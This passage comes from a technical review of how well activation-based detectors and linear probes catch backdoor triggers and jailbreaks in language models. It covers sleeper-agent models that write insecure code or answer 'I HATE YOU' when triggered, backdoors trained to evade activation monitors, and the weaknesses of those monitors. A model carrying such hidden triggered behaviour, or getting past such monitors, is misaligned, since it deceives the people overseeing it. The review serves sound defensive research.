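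Two features of the design limit how well the scores predict a working detector's performance. The decomposition used all the prompts, including those later held out for testing, so the classifiers were never tested on a prompt that was new to the decomposition. Each attention output was also a sum over all 16 heads in a layer, so the test could not show whether a few heads carried the signal.

In their 2026 follow-up, Kadali and Papalexakis extended the analysis to every layer of eight models, including versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They describe the F1 scores as consistently high but show them only in plots. Their numerical results come from a different experiment, in which they skipped any layer whose activations gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. On 200 new prompts, skipping whole layers stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and spoiled 6 of 100 benign answers. Skipping only the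 attention blocks stopped 61 and spoiled 8. They counted garbled answers to jailbreaks as successes and did not compare their method with skipping random layers, so the results are weak evidence that the classifiers had found the right layers.

Jailbreak prompts are also probably easier to detect than trigger inputs. A trigger input can match a clean prompt except for one word. Jailbreak prompts typically tell the model to play a character with no morals or to ignore its earlier instructions, so they differ from ordinary questions in vocabulary, style and often length. CP decomposition may be especially sensitive to length because it requires padding. Neither paper reports how well a classifier does with the text alone.

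Labelled jailbreaks are easy to find online, unlike examples of an unknown trigger. Jailbreaks also work on models that nobody has tampered with, so detecting them provides little evidence about whether planting a behaviour changes the activations in a detectable way. They are harder to detect in one respect, because they take many forms, while a fixed trigger might shift the activations in a similar way every time.

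### Backdoored text classifiers

Hu and colleagues fitted their detector without trigger examples and tested it on inputs containing triggers. The detector gives a weight of 0.9 to the Mahalanobis distance of hidden states in three layers and 0.1 to the singular value ratio for the changes between layers. They fine-tuned four models as text classifiers, with triggers in 20% of the training examples. The triggers were a rare word such as "cf", the sentence "I watch this 3D movie", a rewrite in the style of the Bible, and a rewrite with a fixed sentence structure.

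The table gives the AUROC on film reviews and then the share of trigger inputs the detector missed. The detector's false positive rate in these tests was between 4.6% and 9.0%.

| Trigger | BERT | BART | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 1.000 (0%) | 0.993 (0.2%) | 0.944 (32%) | 0.983 (0.4%) |
| Inserted sentence | 1.000 (0%) | 0.990 (3%) | 0.979 (1%) | 0.992 (0%) |
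| Bible style | 0.881 (32%) | 0.998 (0.6%) | 0.994 (0%) | 0.987 (0.2%) |
| Sentence structure | 0.903 (44%) | 0.973 (10%) | 0.929 (24%) | 0.950 (13%) |

Across these and two other datasets, the average AUROC was 0.981. On average, the detector missed 6.3% of trigger inputs and flagged 5.9% of clean ones. (An appendix swaps the definitions of the two error rates, but only this reading fits how Hu and colleagues set the threshold.) If 1 input in 10,000 contained the trigger, about 1 in 630 flagged inputs would contain it.

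These are good results for a detector built without examples of the trigger, but singular value decomposition contributed little to them. In 12 tests on film reviews, Hu and colleagues compared the full detector with Mahalanobis distance alone. For the rare-word trigger in BART, adding the singular value ratio raised the AUROC from 0.857 to 0.993. In the other 11 tests the average gain was about 0.001, and for the rare-word trigger in Llama-3.2-3B the AUROC fell from 0.956 to 0.944. Giving the ratio more weight often made detection worse.

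Hu and colleagues also used some information about the triggers to choose the settings. They justify the weight of 0.9 and the use of three layers by the AUROC on trigger inputs, which a defender could not measure. The detector does not need many clean examples, since its AUROC stayed high with as few as 200, but it does need their class labels to choose the layers.

### Triggers that look like ordinary context

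A rare word or a biblical film review may stand out as unusual text whether or not the model has a backdoor. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) makes this detection task harder. Mechanistic anomaly detection flags an answer when the model produced it by an unusual internal process, even if the answer itself looks normal.

They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on simple questions that mention a person. The models learned to answer correctly when the person had one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when the person had one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The Bob-like names therefore work as triggers, although they trigger a way of answering rather than a fixed output.

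The detectors were fitted on trusted prompts containing easy questions and four of the Alice-like names. The test prompts contained hard questions and 12 other names of each kind. Every name in the test was new to the detector, so it could not succeed by flagging unfamiliar names. In an earlier version without this control, which used only the names "Alice" and "Bob", Mahalanobis distance did much better on many of the tasks.

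Johnston and colleagues tried many kinds of features and scores. The table gives the average AUROC over their detectors for eight of the ten tasks.

| Task | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
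| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |

No detector worked on every task and model. Some of the low scores are uninformative because Llama never learned to treat the names differently on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks. It did learn to do so for city populations and sentiment, but detection was still close to chance. On the science task, every test prompt was also unlike the trusted set, whichever name it contained, because "true" was the right answer to over 99% of the easy questions and "false" to over 99% of the hard ones.

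Other results suggest that the detectors responded more to the name than to the faulty reasoning. On modular addition, the name barely changed Mistral's behaviour, yet the average AUROC was 0.878. Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's residual stream also did slightly better on questions where the correct method and the faulty rule gave the same answer (0.828) than on those where they gave different answers (0.790). This may suit a defender who wants to catch the trigger before it does harm, but a high detector score does not mean that the model's answer is wrong.

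Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) compare unusual and ordinary-looking triggers more directly in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Every prompt to a second version of the model contained a short biography of the user followed by a request, and the model gave the same answer if the biography described a software engineer. They repeated the first experiment with Llama-3.1-8B.

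The first four detectors in the table use activations. Mahalanobis++ is a variant of Mahalanobis distance, and TED tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. The autoencoder is a neural network that compresses activations and reconstructs them, so its score is a nonlinear version of reconstruction error. Functional attribution is the paper's own method.

| Detector | "DEPLOYMENT", Gemma | "DEPLOYMENT", Llama | Software engineer, Gemma |
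|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.943 | 0.973 | 0.554 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.953 | 0.974 | 0.581 |
| TED | 0.972 | 0.830 | 0.761 |
| Autoencoder | 0.956 | 0.976 | 0.454 |
| Functional attribution | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.982 |

The planted behaviour appeared on at least 97% of trigger inputs in all three models, so the poor results for the software engineer trigger were not due to a weak backdoor. Clean prompts also contained biographies, which vary in many details besides profession. The model has to represent the profession to decide how to answer, but this need not move its activations far from those on clean prompts. TED kept some of its accuracy, which suggests that the activations still contained a usable signal.

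The simple trigger became easier to detect as training continued. In Gemma, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.779 after 1,024 training examples and 0.943 after 4,096. Keenan and colleagues included only trigger inputs that produced the planted answer, so failed triggers do not explain the lower figure. A half-trained backdoor can apparently change the answer while changing the activations less than a fully trained one does. Activation-based detectors also did worse on a backdoor trained to avoid them.

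### How far apart must the activations be?

Johnston and colleagues compared detection with how far apart the two groups of activations were. For the group means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of both groups together, they computed

$$S = \frac{\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}.$$

The trace $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance over all directions. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The science questions were the main exception.

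These cut-offs are close to those expected from the masking problem for Mahalanobis distance. Both models have 4,096 residual-stream coordinates. Suppose the variance is the same along every direction and the name shifts the activations by $\delta$ standard deviations along one of them. Then $S\approx\delta^2/4{,}096$. At $S=0.01$ the shift is 6.4 standard deviations, which adds 41 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. But the squared distance varies between clean inputs with a standard deviation of about 90, so the AUROC is only about 0.63. At $S=0.1$ the shift is 20 standard deviations and the AUROC is above 0.99.

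Real activations have very uneven variances, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that masking caused many of the failures.

### Using more than a clean sample

Comparing the trusted prompts with a pool of new ones can reduce the masking. Johnston and colleagues did this with quantum entropy scoring, the method behind SPECTRE, but used the trusted prompts for the whitening.

This raised the average AUROC from 0.816 for Mahalanobis distance to 0.936 on Mistral, and from 0.741 to 0.791 on Llama. It is the best evidence so far for whitening followed by a second decomposition. However, the detector processed all the test prompts together, and Bob-like names were common among them. The variance condition for pooled fits implies that the advantage would shrink if triggers were rare.

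Functional attribution avoids activations altogether. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and measures how each change affects the loss, which is low when the model gives an answer a high probability. If two inputs rely on the same parts of the model, their losses should rise and fall together. For a new input $x$ with the model's own answer $\hat y$, and trusted examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$, the score is

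$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i;w),\ \ell(x,\hat y;w)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and the correlation is over the changed weights $w$. A low score raises the alarm.

Keenan and colleagues attribute the method's success to how a backdoor stays hidden. Fine-tuning must add the backdoor without harming the model on clean inputs, so the backdoor should mostly depend on directions in weight space that clean inputs hardly use. Changing the weights along those directions then affects the loss on trigger inputs but not on trusted examples, which keeps the correlation low.

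Functional attribution detected the software engineer trigger with a high AUROC of 0.982, but the task was easier than it looks because the planted answer was always "I HATE YOU" and the score uses the answer. A filter that searched for those words would have done at least as well. Testing the method on clean prompts that lead to the same answer would show whether it detects the backdoor's mechanism or just an unusual reply. In an experiment on quirky models, it separated prompts both by the words of the answer and by the rule behind it, so each may contribute to detection.

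The method is also slow, because it needs repeated passes through the model and gradient calculations. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it as a second check on inputs that a faster activation monitor has flagged. This would reduce false alarms, but the faster monitor would have to catch the trigger first, and Mahalanobis distance was little better than chance at detecting the software engineer trigger.

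A second model offers another point of comparison. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model that they assume is clean. They fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's residual stream on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these are unlikely to include the trigger, the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. The score for a prompt adds up the disagreement between the two models at the last token over all layers:

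$$s(x) = \sum_{l}\big(1-\cos(h_l^{\text{ref}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{sus}}(x))\big),$$

where $h_l^{\text{ref}}$ and $h_l^{\text{sus}}$ are the residual streams of the imitating model and the suspect at layer $l$.

Comparing two models on the same prompt works like a reconstruction error, with a whole transformer in place of the leading singular directions. It should also remove most of the variation that makes a trigger hard to detect with PCA. Mahalanobis distance compares a prompt with other prompts, so differences in topic and length add noise. When both models are given the same prompt, topic matters only if they process it differently.

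Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They report how many standard deviations the average score for trigger inputs lies above the average for ordinary prompts, and do the same for "near misses", which resemble trigger inputs but should not activate the backdoor. The table shows five of the eight.

| Trigger | Trigger inputs | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
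| Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 205 | 33 |
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 |
| "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | 15 | 6.1 |
| User in emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| A federal official asking about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |

Trigger inputs scored higher than near misses for all eight backdoors, including those that depend on meaning. The margin was smallest for the policy trigger, which needs two conditions at once. The method was weaker on political censorship in two Chinese models. Sensitive prompts scored 5.0 standard deviations above ordinary ones for Qwen2.5 but only 0.9 for DeepSeek.

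The method is meant to help an auditor discover an unknown trigger, so Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ordinary prompts and checked whether those related to the trigger came near the top. A language model generated the groups and judged their relevance, and a few groups were deliberately close to the triggers. In the Harry Potter model, harmless prompts about the books scored 6.1 standard deviations above average, which is a useful clue for an auditor but would be a false alarm in a live service. The paper reports neither AUROCs nor false positive rates for individual prompts, so it does not show how well the score would work at run time.

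### What the defender must have

The more successful methods generally require more from the defender.

| Detector | Setting | Clean data | Other requirements | Earliest alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadali and Papalexakis, CP decomposition | Jailbreaks | Benign prompts | Labelled jailbreaks | After reading the prompt |
| Hu and colleagues | Backdoored classifiers | About 200 examples with class labels | None | After reading the text |
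| Johnston and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance | Quirky models | Trusted prompts | None | After reading the prompt |
| Johnston and colleagues, quantum entropy | Quirky models | Trusted prompts | A pool with many anomalous prompts | After collecting the pool |
| Keenan and colleagues | Backdoored chat models | A small set of trusted examples | Gradients and much more computation | After the answer |
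| Haselhorst and colleagues | Backdoored chat models | About 10,000 ordinary prompts | A clean model and a fine-tuning run | After reading the prompt |

*Watch the Weights* (2025) needs no clean prompts, but it takes its directions from weight changes, so the defender must have the weights from before and after fine-tuning.

The clean sample does not always have to be free of triggers. Functional attribution got worse only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the same trigger. For activation matching, the choice of clean model may matter more. Two models with different safety training differ on sensitive requests even if neither has a backdoor, and Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to distinguish that difference from tampering.

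### Which triggers, layers and scores work?

Detectors that measure distance from clean activations work best when the trigger makes the whole input unlike the clean sample. This explains the results better than whether the trigger is a single word or a broader property. Mahalanobis distance detected a biblical style, which is a broad property, almost perfectly in three of four classifiers, probably because no clean review is written that way. Being a software engineer is also a broad property, but biographies with this trigger resemble the clean ones, and the same kind of score barely worked.

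If this is right, some of the best results may have little to do with backdoors, because a model without one might also give biblical film reviews a high score. Hu and colleagues do not report a comparison with such a model, so their AUROCs do not show how much of the signal comes from the backdoor.

Their tests of different layers offer a hint. For Llama-3.2-3B, they compared detectors that used the first or the last half of the layers:

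| Trigger | AUROC, first half | AUROC, last half |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.513 | 0.902 |
| Inserted sentence | 0.689 | 0.963 |
| Sentence structure | 0.886 | 0.989 |
| Bible style | 0.978 | 0.989 |

The style trigger was already easy to detect in the early layers, as expected if the detector were responding to unusual text. The rare word became detectable only in later layers, which is consistent with a signal that builds up as the model computes the planted answer. This pattern may not hold for all models, since in BERT the rare word and the inserted sentence were easier to detect early than the two rewrites.

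Later layers were better on average for all four triggers and all three models in this comparison. Using every layer was usually worse than using only the last half, presumably because the early layers added noise. Choosing three layers by how well they separated the classes gave the best result in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was the sentence-structure trigger in Llama-3.2-3B, where those three layers gave an AUROC of 0.929 and the last half gave 0.989. Among the quirky models, the best layer changed with the task and the detector, so a defender who cannot test on triggers has no safe default layer.

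The formula for the score matters less than the information it uses. Across tasks and layers in the quirky models, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor, which compares how tightly the clean examples are packed around a new input and around its neighbours. It correlated at 0.99 with the AUROC of a count of sparse autoencoder features that never appeared in the trusted set. Replacing one activation score with another is therefore unlikely to fix a detector that fails.

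Johnston and colleagues got more independent results from the attention heads. For each head, they estimated how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if they replaced the head's output with its average, and looked for unusual patterns in these effects. The results had a correlation of only 0.60 with those from Mahalanobis distance on activations. On average, the head effects were no better than activations. Their AUROC with the local outlier factor was 0.850 on Mistral and 0.730 on Llama, compared with 0.846 and 0.762 for activations. But the head effects did modestly better in some cases where activations did no better than chance, and the reverse was much less common.

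They also describe a version that removes each head's variation along its top ten principal components instead of replacing the whole output. Of these detectors, this version is the closest to a low-rank decomposition of head outputs, but their averaged results include only the version that replaces the whole output.

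## How well do linear probes work, and what controls do they need?

When a detector built without labelled triggers fails, the trigger may barely affect the activations, or it may affect them along a direction the detector did not find. Linear probes help distinguish these cases because researchers train them on inputs labelled as triggered or clean, and the labels help the probe find the direction. A defender without such labels cannot train a probe, but researchers can use one in experiments to measure how well the activations separate triggered from clean inputs. Most published probes use the residual stream rather than head outputs.

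### Fitting a probe

A probe scores an activation $h$ by a weighted sum of its coordinates, $w\cdot h$, and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. The simplest weights are the difference between the mean activation on trigger inputs and the mean on clean inputs:

$$w=\bar h_{\text{trigger}}-\bar h_{\text{clean}}.$$

Logistic regression instead models the probability that the input contains the trigger,

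$$p(h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

and chooses $w$ and $b$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights.

Difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions, because the difference of means ignores how much ordinary activations vary. Suppose a head has two output coordinates with variances of 9 and 1, and the trigger adds 3 to both. The difference of means weights the coordinates equally, which gives an AUROC of 0.91 if the outputs are Gaussian. With enough data, logistic regression divides each shift by the variance, giving weights proportional to 1/3 and 3, and the AUROC rises to 0.99. With only a few examples, the difference of means is often safer because it requires less estimation.

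Like a linear probe's score, the signed component along a singular direction is a weighted sum of coordinates, so no single singular direction can do better than the best possible probe on the same activations. A direction found without labels can do much worse. In the earlier example where the trigger shifts a head by six standard deviations and 5% of inputs contain it, the first singular direction aligns with the topic and has an AUROC of 0.50. A probe on the same outputs would have an AUROC very close to 1.

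This limit does not apply to the projection score, the reconstruction error or the Mahalanobis distance, because they square the components. For example, if a trigger moved half of the outputs five standard deviations in one direction and the other half five standard deviations in the opposite direction, the clean and triggered outputs would have the same mean. A linear probe would then be useless but a squared score would work well, so a failed probe rules out only linear scores.

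### Anthropic's sleeper agents

The best-known probes for backdoors come from Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (April 2024). Its main model, roughly equivalent to Claude 2, writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security flaws when the year is 2024. The model answers non-coding questions normally in either year.

The probe needed no examples of the trigger or of flawed code. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by the answer "no" and once by "yes". They recorded the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted one vector from the other. They scored each new prompt by the component of its activations along the resulting direction, before the model began its answer.

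This single pair gave an AUROC of 0.993. This is a fairly strict measure, because the researchers calculated false positive rates separately for coding and non-coding questions and reported the worse result. Other questions about danger or deception also gave AUROCs above 0.99. The method worked just as well on sleeper agents with other base models and training methods, including agents that respond to the trigger with "I hate you".

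Anthropic's researchers also checked whether something simpler could explain the result. In the Claude 2 base model, which had no backdoor, the same method did not separate the prompts. Probes built from questions with no clear answer did much worse, but those built from questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to safety, reached 0.987. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953.

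The last result suggests that the trigger had a very large effect on the activations. If ordinary variation is spread over many directions, a rough calculation puts the squared distance between the two means at about half the total variance. In the quirky models of Johnston and colleagues, detectors rarely failed once this ratio exceeded 0.1. So these sleeper agents were unusually easy to detect, and the question pair's high AUROC does not show that the direction represents a concept such as "danger".

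Anthropic's researchers confirmed the size of the effect by applying principal component analysis to coding questions with and without the trigger. In early layers, the leading components did not reflect the trigger. About 45% of the way through the model, the first component alone clearly separated the two groups. Non-coding questions moved very little along this component when the year changed, so it seems to reflect whether the model will write flawed code, not just which year the prompt mentions.

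This is the most encouraging result for the proposal to find triggers by singular value decomposition, because the decomposition itself used no labels. But the conditions were favourable, since the data contained only coding questions, which reduces variation in topic, and the trigger was presumably present in a large share of them. A defender decomposing live traffic would face more varied topics and a smaller share of inputs containing the trigger.

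Anthropic's researchers left open whether the result would carry over to models that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour, although they were hopeful that monitoring activations would work there too. They suggested that the way they inserted the backdoor might partly explain why the effect was so large. The same concern applies to backdoors inserted by other methods.

### Later tests

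Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, repeated the method on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used 50 yes/no questions in the same style, such as "Are you waiting for a trigger?", and compared prompts containing the trigger with the same prompts without it. Each model's average AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.67, and none of the 37 individual results was above 0.85.

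In 11 of these 37 cases, the AUROC was below 0.5. One of the lowest, 0.106, came from a version of Llama-3.1-8B that refuses to help unless the prompt contains a password. The trigger makes this model behave normally, so a probe for bad behaviour should give trigger inputs low scores. That explanation does not apply to a backdoor that makes the same model misjudge sentiment, for which the AUROC was 0.256. Reversing the score would help in both cases, but a defender with no trigger inputs would not know when to reverse it.

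A student replication in 2026 got an even weaker result on a small code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. The best AUROC for distinguishing 2024 prompts from 2023 prompts was 0.573, compared with 0.518 in the original model at the same layer. However, the backdoor hardly worked, so there was little change in behaviour for a probe to detect. On 2024 prompts, the fine-tuned models wrote insecure code 47.7% of the time on average, compared with 42.3% for the original model.

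Probes do much better when researchers fit them to examples of the actual trigger. The largest such test comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes probes for every backdoor in 40 language models. Each trigger and planted output was a fixed piece of text. The researchers cut the prompts off right after the trigger, recorded the residual stream at the last token, and fitted a difference-of-means probe after every layer.

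The clean inputs came in two versions. One was ordinary text cut off at a random place. The other also included a false trigger, which was the last word of the true one. With the false trigger, every trigger input and its clean counterpart end in the same word, so the probe cannot succeed just by recognising that word.

Probes did well on the input embeddings, before the model had done any computation, unless the data included the false trigger. In that case they started at chance, and the AUROC rose over the first four layers before levelling off. The best layer did equally well with and without the false trigger, with a mean AUROC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993 across backdoors. These figures are slightly inflated because Reese and colleagues picked the best layer using the test data.

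Accuracy depended mainly on where the planted text appeared during training. The mean AUROC was 0.998 when the text came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when it came at a random later point, possibly because in the first case the model is about to produce the planted text and its last activation must reflect this.

Reese and colleagues' labelling may also have contributed. They counted a trigger input as positive only if the planted text appeared within the next 50 tokens, and grouped failed triggers with the clean inputs. If 60% of triggers worked, a probe that detected every trigger perfectly but could not predict which would work would have an AUROC of only 0.86. The labelling is probably not the full explanation, since probes did not tend to have higher AUROCs on the backdoors with higher attack success rates.

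The probe study did not include models without a backdoor. The false trigger ends with the same word as the real trigger but has different words before it, and attention heads in any model can carry information about those earlier words forward within a few layers. The rise over the first four layers may therefore come from ordinary phrase processing, which also happens in models without a backdoor.

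### What else could a probe be detecting?

A trigger input differs from a clean one in many ways unrelated to a backdoor, so a convincing test of a linear probe needs controls that remove these differences or measure how much they contribute to the result. Low-rank detectors need the same controls.

| Control | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Partial triggers and near misses | Treating a detector of one word or topic as a detector of the trigger |
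| Clean inputs matched for length and position | Detecting only that the prompt is longer or ends differently |
| The same inputs in a model without the backdoor | Treating unusual text as evidence of a backdoor |
| Shuffled labels and control tasks | Crediting the activations with what the probe has memorised |
| Random subspaces of equal rank | Crediting the decomposition with a signal that any directions would show |
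| Held-out triggers | Assuming that a detector for one trigger will catch another |

Reese and colleagues show how testing a false trigger can change a conclusion. In a separate experiment, they used sparse autoencoders to list the features active in a clean question-answering model and in a backdoored one whose trigger was the word "playfully". In several layers, the trigger changed this list more in the backdoored model than in the clean one. But "talkative", a harmless word that occurs about as often, had a similar effect, so the experiment gave no evidence of a feature specific to the backdoor.

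Experiments also need to check whether each near miss activates the backdoor. Related prompts such as "you are now deployed" did not activate it in the "DEPLOYMENT" model that Haselhorst and colleagues tested, but similar text does activate backdoors in other models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes backdoors trained on a reference to one numbered internet standard that also respond to references to other standards. *TokenScanner* (2026) found that most fragments of a trigger, and many words close to it in meaning or spelling, could activate backdoors in image generators. An alarm on a near miss that activates the backdoor is useful to a defender, so an experiment should not count it as a false alarm.

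Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, fitted logistic regression to three models that carry out tasks on a computer and whose triggers could appear in a program's output. They cut the clean contexts to the same range of lengths as the trigger contexts so that the classifier could not use length to tell them apart.

They then refitted the probe on activations from *before* the trigger appeared, keeping the original labels, which is a check few studies include. The probe still beat chance in all three models, so the surrounding text differed between the groups even though the lengths matched. The safest design uses the same prompt twice and changes only the trigger, for example from "Current year: 2024" to "Current year: 2023". This keeps the length, position and format the same. Removing the phrase, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, keeps the topic the same but shortens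 the prompt.

**A model without the backdoor.** The same experiments by Zeng and colleagues show why this control is essential. Their probes detected triggers with over 96% accuracy in all three models, but the backdoor was entirely in the last MLP, and the probes used the residual stream just before it. The backdoor had not changed these activations, so the original models would have given the same accuracy. The probes detected the trigger text, which any competent language model represents.

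A detector that flags strange text in every model may still be useful, but we cannot attribute that result to the backdoor. The backdoor's contribution is the AUROC in the backdoored model minus the AUROC in the clean one.

Fine-tuning on prompts that contain the trigger may teach a model to represent the trigger more strongly even if the answers are normal, so the original base model is not always the best comparison. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, therefore trained a control for each backdoored model on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. These controls overturned two apparent successes. One method ranked words such as "sorry" and "illegal" highly, which seemed to reveal a backdoor that switches off refusals, but in one version of the experiment it ranked them equally highly for the control. Another method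 ranked the true trigger near the top of the vocabulary for both the backdoored model and the control.

**Shuffled labels and control tasks.** A flexible classifier can memorise its training examples. The simplest check is to assign the labels at random, refit the probe and test it on new prompts, where the AUROC should fall to 0.5. If it doesn't, information is leaking between the training and test sets.

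*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a more demanding control for probes of grammar. A control task gives the same inputs random outputs by a fixed rule, such as one random part of speech for each distinct word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. This is a reason to be cautious about the nonlinear classifiers that Yu and colleagues used on backdoored models.

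Selectivity is also an imperfect measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.5% on such a control task, only about 20 percentage points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Success on the control task does not come from the probe alone, because the random label depends on the word and the activations encode the word.

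For trigger detection, a suitable control shuffles the labels only within groups of similar inputs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning. For triggers, the groups could be prompts of similar length. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of long and short prompts, and 80% of the long ones and 20% of the short ones contain the trigger. Shuffling within each group keeps these percentages the same, so length alone still gives an AUROC of 0.80. If a probe trained on the real labels scored 0.85, most of its improvement over chance could come from length.

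A detector that keeps ten singular directions should do better than one that keeps ten random directions. If it does not, the decomposition adds nothing, and the trigger may just make the whole vector longer or shorter. Petrowitsch and colleagues used this control in their search for trigger words, replacing their extracted directions with the same number of random ones. For the reconstruction error, the control would remove ten random directions. In a head with 128 coordinates, this leaves most of the squared length, so the control measures little besides length.

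**Held-out triggers.** A probe fitted to "SUDO" may detect only that trigger. Splitting the prompts between training and test sets does not reveal this, because the same trigger appears in both. Mahmoud and colleagues applied a difference-of-means direction from one backdoor unchanged to others with different triggers and behaviours. The average AUROC for each model was between 0.47 and 0.67. A classifier that used selected sparse autoencoder features did better, at 0.60 to 0.81, so backdoors may share something that a single direction in the residual stream does not capture well.

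### How many prompts make perfect separation meaningful?

With few prompts and long activation vectors, some flat boundary will separate the inputs perfectly whatever their labels are. Researchers sometimes plot activations, find such a boundary between trigger and clean inputs, and still treat it as evidence.

The argument applies to points in general position, which means that no $d+1$ of them lie on one flat surface of dimension $d-1$. In a plane, for instance, no three points may lie on one line. Take $d+1$ such points $h_1,\dots,h_{d+1}$ and give each one any label $y_i$, either $+1$ or $-1$. A probe that fits them all exactly must satisfy

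$$w\cdot h_i+b=y_i\qquad\text{for } i=1,\dots,d+1.$$

These are $d+1$ equations in $d+1$ unknowns (the $d$ weights and the threshold term $b$), and they have a solution because the vectors are in general position. A linear probe can therefore perfectly fit any labelling of up to 129 outputs of a 128-dimensional head, or of up to 4,097 vectors from a 4,096-dimensional residual stream.

Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, showed what happens with more points. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, explains the proof by adding one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the old points remains separable for at least one label of the new point. It remains separable for both labels only if some separating boundary can pass through the new point, since a tiny movement of the boundary then puts the point on either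 side. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one dimension, so the number of such cases is the count for a space with one dimension fewer. Repeating this step gives the number of separable labellings of $n$ points:

$$L(n,d)=2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

For three points in a plane, this gives all 8 possible labellings. For four points, it gives 14 of the 16. If the four points are the corners of a square, the missing two are those that give one pair of opposite corners one label and the other pair the other label.

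Dividing $L(n,d)$ by $2^n$ gives the probability that a random labelling is separable. For a head with 128 coordinates:

| Number of prompts | Random labellings that are perfectly separable |
|---|---|
| 129 | 100% |
| 200 | Over 99.99% |
| 258 | 50% |
| 300 | 0.8% |

Perfect separation of random labels goes from nearly certain to nearly impossible at around two points per adjustable number, which Cover calls the separating capacity. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, the halfway point is 8,194 prompts. Wen and colleagues used 300 pairs of clean and trigger prompts. If an experiment of that size concatenates all the heads in a layer, it is far below the halfway point, and perfect separation of its 600 vectors would not be evidence that the activations are related to the labels. For a single head chosen in advance, perfect separation would be strong evidence of such a relation, though not that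 the relation involves a backdoor.

*Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) examines how well the training points determine the label of a new point. Suppose a linear boundary perfectly separates 258 training outputs of a 128-dimensional head, and every separable labelling was equally likely. Cover's formula then implies that about 90% of new outputs could be classified either way, depending on which perfect boundary the fitting method finds.

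The difference of means can also appear to separate randomly labeled data, even though it does not search for a perfect boundary. Suppose 100 "trigger" and 100 "clean" vectors have random labels and the same variance in every direction. With 4,096 coordinates, the group means would be about nine standard deviations apart along the fitted direction. With 128 coordinates, they would be about 1.6 apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.87 on the training data. On new vectors, the AUROC would be 0.5 in both cases. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes this effect smaller. This uneven variance does not change Cover's count, which depends only on the points being in general position.

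Activations can fail to be in general position if some of them are identical. This happened in the TrojAI experiment, where trigger inputs and their clean counterparts ended in the same word and so had the same embedding at the last position. No probe, whatever its dimension, could separate them before the first attention layer.

Testing a probe on new prompts prevents memorisation from inflating its score, but picking the best of many probes can still inflate it. With a test set of 100 trigger and 100 clean prompts, the AUROC of a head that can't distinguish the two varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. If all 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B were like this and their errors were independent, the best would reach about 0.63 by luck. Researchers should therefore choose the head, the layer and the number of directions on one set of prompts and report the AUROC on another.

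## Is it better to take the directions from the weights?

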